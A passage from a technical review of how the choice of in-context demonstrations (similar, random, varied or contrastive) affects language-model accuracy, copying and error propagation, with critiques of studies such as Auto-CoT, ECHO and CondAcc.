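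The experiments tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. Each language had one test set of general text and another of medical, legal or religious text from a different distribution than the training data. Models trained with random examples gained little from a closely related example at test time. Models trained with similar examples used close matches well, but in most settings they did worse when the prompt had none. Contrastive training gave good results both with and without close matches.

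In one failure under a shift to medical texts, Qwen 2.5 had been trained with similar examples but was given five random ones. The query was "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials". The model answered with the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", copied word for word from the prompt. The two English sentences share little besides the word "contains". After contrastive training, the model tried to translate the query.

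To measure copying more generally, Malu and colleagues scrambled which translation went with which input in each prompt, then checked whether the output resembled a translation attached to an unrelated input. Training with similar examples produced more of this copying than the other two methods. Real prompts don't look like this, as the researchers acknowledge, so the test is better evidence of a model's tendency to copy than of how often it would copy in use.

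"Contrast" here means that some examples are closer to the query than others, which is different from variety among the examples. Malu and colleagues argue that contrast within a single prompt is important, but their control experiment does not support this. Training on a mixture of prompts, some with only random examples and others with only similar ones, worked as well as the contrastive method without paraphrases. The study is good evidence that training affects copying, but it does not show that a varied prompt reduces copying in a model whose weights are fixed.

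### Repeating a mistake in the reasoning

Randomly scattered wrong labels do limited damage. Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMa-2-70B film reviews with a growing share of random labels, and its accuracy stayed fairly constant until that share reached 60%. About half of random labels are right by chance in a two-label task, so roughly 30% of the labels were wrong at that point. With 140 examples, all randomly labelled, accuracy fell by 35 points. Lyu and colleagues found that random labels hurt GPT-J much more when attached to the examples nearest to the query.

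Faults in reasoning may be more serious. In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes the steps that lead to its answer. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) shuffled parts of eight hand-written demonstrations for MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell from 92% to 44% when they shuffled the reasoning, and to 17% when they shuffled the final answers.

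They wanted to avoid writing demonstrations by hand, so they had GPT-3 write the reasoning after the words "Let's think step by step". Without any examples, this method got 128 of the 600 problems wrong. They then gave the model eight other problems with its own generated solutions, choosing either the problems nearest to the query or random ones. Accuracy was 82.8% with the nearest problems and 86.2% with random ones. Their figures imply the following numbers of errors:

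| Problems | Errors, nearest examples | Errors, random examples |
|---|---|---|
| 128 that the model got wrong without examples | 60 | 33 |
| 472 that it got right without examples | 43 | 50 |
| All 600 | 103 | 83 |

The nearest examples worked slightly better on problems the model could already solve. Their whole disadvantage came from problems it got wrong, where the solutions to similar problems were also likely to be wrong.

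In one such problem, a chef must cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8 and needs 9 minutes for each. The task is to find how long the rest will take, which is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The nearest examples were the same problem with other numbers, and their generated solutions gave the time for all the potatoes instead of the rest. The model made the same mistake and answered 135. With random examples it answered 63, although one of those examples, about restaurant bills, also contained a mistake.

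Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity". When people wrote the reasoning, similar examples did better than random ones by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on AQuA, another mathematics dataset. This fits their explanation, although a cleaner comparison would have used correct and faulty reasoning for the same problems.

### Spreading the errors

Their remedy, Auto-CoT, builds one varied prompt for the whole dataset:

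1. Group the questions' embeddings into as many clusters as the prompt will have demonstrations, usually eight.
2. In each cluster, start with the question nearest the centre and have the model write out its reasoning.
3. Keep the question if it has at most 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its solution has at most five steps. Otherwise try the next nearest question.
4. Put the resulting demonstrations before every query.

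Zhang and colleagues justify the clustering by supposing that all the model's mistakes fall in one of the eight clusters. A prompt with one question from each cluster then has at most one wrong demonstration, so at least 7/8, or 87.5%, are right. They mistakenly describe this minimum share as the chance that all eight are right, which depends only on how often the model is right in the bad cluster. In the worst cluster they found on MultiArith, the model got 52.3% of the questions wrong, so a random pick from it would be right 47.7% of the time.

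For a query in that cluster, nearest-neighbour selection may take all eight demonstrations from the same cluster, and on average 4.2 of them would then be wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the chance that all eight were right would be 0.477⁸, or about 0.3%.

However, the assumption that all errors share a cluster is too strong. If the eight clusters were equally large, the worst one would contain about 39 of the 128 errors. The table shows the average number of wrong demonstrations out of eight in that case.

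| Selection | Query in the worst cluster | Query in another cluster | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the query's cluster | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Random | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One from each cluster | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Clustering keeps errors from concentrating on the queries that the model is most likely to get wrong anyway, but it does not reduce the average number of errors here. Random selection prevents this concentration almost as well.

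The length filter did more to reduce the number of errors. On MultiArith, Auto-CoT produced an average of 1.3 wrong demonstrations without the filter and 0.3 with it. On AddSub, another arithmetic dataset, the average fell from 5 to 1.7. Since an average of five out of eight demonstrations were wrong without the filter, despite the clustering, errors in practice can be spread across several clusters rather than concentrated in one.

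Zhang and colleagues ran a better test of variety on MultiArith, comparing prompts that had the same number of wrong demonstrations but drew their examples either from the query's own cluster or from all the clusters. Errors lowered accuracy less with the varied prompts, and it did not drop much even when half the demonstrations were wrong. This supports the idea that a model is more likely to repeat a mistake when several similar examples contain it. But the varied prompts may also have helped by covering more skills.

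Auto-CoT beat hand-written demonstrations on nine of ten reasoning datasets and tied on the other, with an average gain of 1.1 points. This shows that automatic examples can replace manual ones, but it does not measure the value of variety. On MultiArith, varied prompts with only correct demonstrations reached 93.7% accuracy when they used the most central questions in each cluster and 88.7% when they used the least central, so typical examples worked better than unusual ones.

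### Varied questions with uniform reasoning

Varied questions can have solutions written in a similar style. Jin and Lu (2024) argue in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* that the mixed solution styles in Auto-CoT's prompts make the prompts harder to learn from. Their method, ECHO, starts by clustering questions and generating solutions, much as Auto-CoT does. It then picks one demonstration at a time and has the model rewrite that demonstration's reasoning, using the others as examples. After a few rounds, the solutions follow a common pattern.

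With GPT-3.5 on the same ten datasets, Auto-CoT averaged 79.2%. ECHO averaged 80.9% in its main setting, which rewrote each solution once. The best of the three settings in the main comparison used more clusters and four rounds of rewriting, and averaged 82.0%. Jin and Lu's headline gain of 2.8% comes from that setting. In the main setting, the gain was 1.7 points, and over 40% of it came from one artificial task, joining the last letters of several words.

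Rewriting may also correct mistakes, so uniform style is not the only possible reason for the gain. Jin and Lu argue that each round should make the solutions at least as accurate as before. Researchers could separate the two effects by rewriting solutions that are already correct, once in a common style and once in mixed styles. ECHO kept the questions spread over clusters, so its results do not contradict Auto-CoT's case for varied questions. They agree with the Bayesian argument for varying the content of demonstrations while keeping their wording consistent.

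### How much of this holds under a shift

Kossen and colleagues' test with repeated queries, the Auto-CoT experiments and the main ECHO comparison all drew examples and queries from the same dataset. They show that examples similar to the query can mislead a model, but not that variety helps more when the query comes from a different dataset. The spread of errors from examples to answers could even matter less in that case, because a distant example is less likely to lead a model into the same mistake.

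The best evidence on a change of domain comes from the method Lyu and colleagues built to reduce copying. It needs no labelled examples. It finds sentences similar to the query in a large collection of text and gives them random labels. To discourage copying, it replaces each sentence with the one next to it in the collection, and replaces labels such as "great" and "terrible" with synonyms such as "good" and "bad". The model still chooses between the original labels.

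Six of the nine test datasets came from domains that the collection covered, such as product reviews and tweets. The other three contained film reviews, which it did not cover. These are GPT-J's average scores with 16 examples, under the channel method and under ordinary prediction:

| Examples | Covered, channel | Not covered, channel | Covered, ordinary | Not covered, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
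| None | 61.0 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| Random sentences | 60.7 | 62.9 | 59.4 | 56.1 |
| Nearest sentences | 58.5 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 53.9 |
| Nearest, with copying reduced | 65.8 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 64.8 |

On film reviews, which were outside the covered domains, the nearest sentences did worse than random ones by 6.6 and 2.2 points under the two methods. The changes meant to reduce copying added about 11 points under both methods on film reviews, compared with 7.3 and 1.7 points on the covered domains. Copying therefore seems to have done more harm when the queries came from a domain that wasn't covered.

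One reason for caution is that the nearest sentences should resemble the query less when its domain is missing from the collection, so copying should be weaker there, not stronger. The gap may instead reflect the choice of datasets. For instance, the changes lowered the score on tweets by about 12 points under ordinary prediction, which pulls down the average for covered domains. Random labels also make copying unusually harmful, since a copied answer would often be right if the examples were correctly labelled.

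### How to tell less copying from better coverage

If TopK-Div beats TopK on shifted queries, the varied prompt may have led the model to copy less, or it may have supplied something the query needed. Synonym labels offer a way to tell which, because they make copying harder without changing the inputs, so the prompt's coverage of the query stays the same.

The test needs a task with many possible answers, such as sorting customers' questions into 50 categories. If there are only two labels and the nearest example's label is wrong for the query, any error will match that label, whether or not the model copied it. Researchers would run both rules on the same shifted queries, first with the usual category names in the examples and then with synonyms. The model would choose from the usual names both times.

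If TopK-Div led by 6 points with the usual names and by 1 point with synonyms, most of the gain would likely come from reduced copying. In that case, most of the errors that TopK makes and TopK-Div avoids should also be ones where the model gave the nearest example's category. If the lead stayed at 6 points, better coverage would be a more plausible explanation, especially if the gain came from queries with parts that TopK's examples didn't cover.

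Synonyms could make the task less clear and so change how much the model needs from its examples. A second version of the test could keep the usual names and compare sets of examples that cover the same parts and are equally similar to the query. The sets would differ only in whether the example nearest the query shares its category. A gain from variety that appears only when the categories differ would be strong evidence that variety reduces copying. Also running both versions on queries from the examples' own dataset would show whether the gain depends on the distribution shift.

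## Correlational evidence: are the sets that work well also varied?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose demonstrations by a fixed rule and then measured accuracy. They can also start by finding sets of demonstrations that work well and then measure how varied those sets are. If variety matters a lot, these sets should be more varied than randomly chosen ones.

### Finding good examples by trial

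Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, tested how well different sets of examples work on five classification tasks, including judging film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions and sorting news by topic. They used GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-13B. For each task, they built at least 40,000 random prompts of three or four examples from a pool of about 1,000 labelled examples, and measured each prompt's accuracy on 50 validation questions per class.

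They then scored the examples in two ways. CondAcc gives each example the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it, which on the two-class tasks means about 400 prompts. Datamodels fits a linear formula for each validation question:

$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w(z_j, j)$$

The margin is how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one, and $w(z_j, j)$ is the contribution of example $z_j$ in position $j$. An example's Datamodels score is the number of its positive weights across all positions and questions.

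Chang and Jia kept the 20 highest-scoring examples, balanced between the classes, and drew 50 random prompts from them. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

| Prompts drawn from | GPT-J | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| The full pool | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| 20 random examples | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| The examples in the five best prompts | 69.1 | 66.1 |
| 20 examples chosen by Datamodels | 72.4 | 69.1 |
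| 20 examples chosen by CondAcc | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Averaged over both models, CondAcc gains 7.7 points over the full pool and Datamodels gains 6.3. With GPT-J, four CondAcc examples scored slightly higher than 24 random ones on film reviews (86.7% against 85.8%). On two of the five tasks, though, the longer random prompts scored 5 to 7 points higher.

### How varied the good examples were

Chang and Jia compared the variety of the CondAcc examples with that of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. They measured variety in the raw text (Div-I) and in sentence embeddings (Div-F). By both measures, the good examples were no more varied than random ones overall, and on the yes-or-no questions and the news articles they were sometimes less varied.

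The examples with the lowest CondAcc scores had unusually varied wording because many were long, and long texts contain more distinct words. Measured by their embeddings, however, these subsets were often less varied than random ones. This is weak evidence for variety, since it suggests that too little may go with poor results even if extra variety brings no benefit.

They also plotted each example by its Datamodels weights and found that the good examples clustered tightly. This adds little evidence, because Datamodels selects examples whose weights are mostly positive, so they must lie in the same region of the plot, and CondAcc measures much the same thing.

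Good examples also differed between models. On each task, GPT-J and OPT-13B shared between one and four of their 20 best examples, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. A set of texts is equally varied whichever model is used, so variety cannot explain most of what made these examples good.

### The same examples on shifted queries

To test a change of dataset, Chang and Jia used examples from SST-2 on IMDb, a different set of film reviews, and examples from BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions, on a "contrast set" of edited BoolQ questions. These are averages over the two models:

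| Demonstrations | Queries | Full pool | CondAcc | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 73.2 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 82.9 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| BoolQ | BoolQ | 63.1 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| BoolQ | Contrast set | 58.2 | 59.5 | 59.1 |

CondAcc's average gain shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7 under the shift, partly because IMDb reviews were easier and left less room to improve. The worst prompts improved more than the average. With GPT-J on IMDb, the least accurate of the 50 prompts scored 63.6% when the examples came from the full pool and 84.8% when they came from the CondAcc examples.

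Examples can therefore transfer better than random ones without being more varied. Chang and Jia did not test whether, among the good prompts, the more varied ones transfer best.

### What scoring examples one at a time can miss

Both scores rate single examples, but diversity is a property of a set. Suppose an example is useful only alongside one particular other example. In four-shot prompts from a pool of 1,000, the two appear together in about one of the 400 prompts that contain the first, so CondAcc would barely reflect the benefit. Two near-copies of a good example would both score highly. The method finds examples that work well alongside most others, and these need not complement each other.

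The accuracy of the Datamodels formula partly addresses this objection. The formula adds up the contributions of the examples, so it would predict poorly if an example's value depended heavily on its neighbours. Yet on new prompts its predictions correlated with the models' actual margins at 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the task and model. That leaves very roughly 7% to 30% of the variation (one minus the squared correlation) for everything else, including any effect of variety.

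However, Chang and Jia fitted the formula separately for each pattern of labels, so it already accounts for variety in the labels. Random draws from 1,000 examples also seldom put near-copies in the same prompt. The good fit suggests that more variety than random draws provide matters little, but it gives almost no evidence about prompts as repetitive as those TopK can produce.

### Affinity and diversity inside a model

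Kato, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Affinity and Diversity*, reached a more favourable conclusion by measuring variety inside the model. They used Llama 3 8B, ten classification datasets and 2 to 16 random demonstrations per query. For each dataset they located an induction head, an attention component that finds earlier text resembling the current text and promotes whatever followed it. From this head they took a vector $d_i$ at the label of each demonstration and a vector $d_q$ at the end of the query, and defined

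$$\text{affinity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos(d_q, d_i), \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{tr}\,\text{Cov}(d_1, \dots, d_K)$$

Affinity is how closely the demonstrations match the query on average, as the induction head compares them. Diversity is how widely the label vectors spread around their mean.

Kato and colleagues sorted the queries by each measure, grouped them in bins of 30 and compared accuracy across bins. Accuracy generally rose with affinity. For diversity, they fitted a flexible curve and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation between bins that the curve explains. $R^2$ was high on nearly all the datasets.

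A curve that falls or bends can have a high $R^2$ too, so a high $R^2$ does not show that accuracy rises with diversity. Most of the datasets had 512 test queries and so only about 17 bins, which a flexible curve can fit closely even when much of the pattern is noise. There is some evidence that accuracy rises with diversity. With 16 demonstrations on SST-2, the rank correlation between the two was positive, and plots for three other datasets show the same tendency.

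Easy queries can't explain a link between diversity and accuracy, because the demonstrations were chosen at random and Llama processes them before the query, so the label vectors cannot depend on the query. Easy queries could, however, explain part of the link between affinity and accuracy. Other properties of the demonstrations could still explain a link between diversity and accuracy.

### Why the two findings can both hold

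The two papers most likely disagree because they measured different things. Chang and Jia measured the variety of inputs, whereas Kato and colleagues measured diversity using vectors taken at the labels. A prompt in which every label is "positive" would probably have low diversity by the second measure, however much the reviews differ. Two random examples from a balanced two-class dataset have the same label half the time.

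Prompts whose examples all have the same label often fail. When Chang and Jia gave GPT-J four random film reviews with the same label, its accuracy was about 52%, close to guessing, compared with 78% for mixed labels. They excluded these prompts from their main comparison. The correlation that Kato and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect the balance of labels, which Chang and Jia had largely controlled. Mixed labels aren't always necessary, though. OPT-13B reached 84.5% with four positive reviews chosen by Datamodels, slightly more than its 81.3% with mixed labels.

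Chang and Jia suggest another explanation. A fixed prompt drawn at random is already fairly varied, whereas a prompt built from the query's nearest neighbours may be very repetitive, so a diversity rule has repetition to correct only in the second case. This fits both the GeoQuery results, where TopK-Div beat TopK by a wide margin, and the finding by Margatina and colleagues that a fixed varied prompt was only slightly better than a random one.

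The quality of individual examples also confounds the comparison. If clear, typical reviews work best, a search for good examples will find reviews that resemble each other, even if variety would help when the examples are equally good. The long texts in the bad subsets made the wording more varied and may have lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to variety.

Researchers could use the results that Chang and Jia released to separate quality from variety. They could predict each prompt's accuracy from its individual examples, then test whether actual accuracy exceeds the prediction by more when the prompt is more varied. The 20 good examples for each task can also be combined into 4,845 sets of four, enough to compare varied and uniform sets of similar quality on IMDb.

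### Prompts with dozens or hundreds of examples

The choice of examples may matter less for newer models, which accept much longer prompts. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that in short prompts, retrieving relevant examples worked far better than selecting them at random, but that the gap narrowed as the prompts grew.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested this on 18 datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The diversity rule selected one example from each of 64 clusters. The table shows how often each rule beat 64 random examples by a statistically significant margin.

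| Rule | Translation | Summarization | Reasoning | Classification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the query | 1 of 18 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 54 |
| Most varied | 0 of 18 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 15 | 7 of 54 |

The researchers conclude that careful selection is rarely worth the effort in long prompts. They found that 64 examples usually spanned more than 80% of the volume that the whole dataset occupied in embedding space, regardless of the selection rule. This agrees with the coverage explanation and with the Bayesian prediction that careful selection matters less as prompts get longer.

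But the diversity rule won six of 15 classification comparisons, and chance would produce fewer than one such win. For translation and summarization, the researchers ran each setting only three times, which is too few to detect a small gain reliably. The results are stronger evidence against a large, general benefit than for the rules being equal.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found less support for random selection in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash between 50 and 200 examples on four datasets. Random selection did worst overall, varied selection did somewhat better, and choosing examples similar to the query usually did best among the simple rules. Combining 20 similar examples with a larger random or varied set matched similarity selection where similarity selection was strongest, and beat it on two datasets.

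TREC, one of the four datasets, sorts questions into 50 categories. Accuracy under similarity selection barely changed after 50 examples, while random selection kept improving up to 200. This could be because larger random sets cover more categories. If the categories were equally common, 50 random examples would miss any given one 36% of the time, and 200 would miss it 2% of the time. Tasks with many answers may need longer prompts before random selection catches up with similarity selection. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions online, also found that retrieval with a Mistral model substantially outperformed random selection in multiclass tasks at every prompt length tested.

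Golchin and colleagues also tried pools of only 100 examples. They filled part of a 100-example prompt with the examples nearest the query, even if that repeated some and left others out. At the best proportions, this less varied prompt beat showing the whole pool by about 3% to 6%, or between four and nine more correct answers on 150 test questions.

In short prompts for smaller models, the choice of demonstrations still makes a clear difference. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict whether a random set of demonstrations would work for a given query. Choosing sets with these predictions improved average accuracy by up to 3.4% over other learned selection methods with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

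### When no examples are better

For mathematics, the choice between varied and similar examples may matter less than whether to include any. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder dataset. They chose eight worked examples at random, by similarity, by complexity or by diversity rules including DPP and MMR. With recent, capable models, almost none of these prompts beat a plain instruction to reason step by step. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained from examples.

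Cheng and colleagues also found that common test software had scored prompts without examples too low. The software took the last number in the response as the answer, even when the model had boxed its answer earlier. Worked examples raised scores partly by teaching the model the expected format.

The same problem may affect the mathematics results of Xiao and colleagues. Gemma-2-9B scored 16% on GSM8K without examples and 84% with four, a jump too large to reflect new skill alone. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53% on GSM8K and 65% on GSM-Plus-Mini, but with examples it scored much lower on GSM-Plus-Mini than on GSM8K. If the examples mainly supplied the format, as they seemed to on SQuAD, that would help explain why the selection rules led to similar scores.

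When Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B did about as well as it had with the original text. A model that makes little use of the content of its examples cannot benefit much from their variety.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of steps before answering, can do worse when given examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, solved problems that closely matched each query. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%.

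Wang and colleagues name copying as one cause. In their illustration, the query was about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and the example was about making two four-digit numbers as close as possible. Both used the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied the example's step of splitting them into two groups that each sum to about 18. They argue that this step doesn't account for what divisibility by 22 requires. The illustration is weak, though, because the eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 does require the digits in odd and even positions to sum to 18 each. Removing the examples after the model had finished reasoning but before it wrote its answer recovered part of the loss.

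Variety might help under these conditions by limiting copying. But Wang and colleagues tested only the closest examples, not random or varied ones, so their experiment shows that close matches can harm a reasoning model, but not that a mixed set would harm it less. Their remedy has the model compare the example with the query, extract the useful idea and then solve the query without seeing the example. It raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%.

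Other results are similar. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning about everyday situations with altered rules. Examples lowered the accuracy of a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on this test from 100% to between 88% and 98%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions generally improved the MATH-500 results of a base model, meaning one not yet trained to follow instructions. It used no examples on harder problems, because examples can limit how long a model reasons.

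### Larger and newer models

Increasing model size alone does not seem to remove the effect of variety. On GeoQuery, TopK-Div's lead over TopK was no smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama than for a 1-billion-parameter one. That test and a similar one on SciQ used examples from the queries' own dataset, so they don't show whether this holds for shifted queries.

The test on harder mathematics problems does include larger models. The table shows Div's lead over TopK in percentage points, averaged over four and eight shots.

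| Models | Examples from the same dataset | Easier examples (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and Gemma 9B | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| Llama 70B and Gemma 27B | −2.2 | +0.7 |

The shift moved the comparison about 3 points in Div's favour in both groups, but Div's final lead with the larger models is only three or four of the 500 problems.

Demonstrations also remain useful to recent models when a task depends on information they lack or use poorly. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), worked examples raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.552 to 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Model size also matters. *GRAD* (2025), which trains a model to write demonstrations for each query, reports that smaller models did better without them on datasets unlike its training data, while a 14-billion-parameter model gained considerably from them on similar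 ones.

No published study seems to compare varied and uniform demonstrations on the strongest models of 2026. The closest is *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026). They placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid, showed the model a random walk between neighbouring fruits, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle with the fruits in different places.

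Matsutani and colleagues found that up to 32 demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, even when the demonstrations used a differently shaped grid than the query. The models' internal activity represented the query's grid about equally well with or without demonstrations, but the demonstrations changed how much the models relied on that representation to answer. Demonstrations that differ from the query can therefore help a model use information it already represents about the query. However, the study varied the number of demonstrations and did not compare 32 different arrangements of fruit with 32 similar ones.
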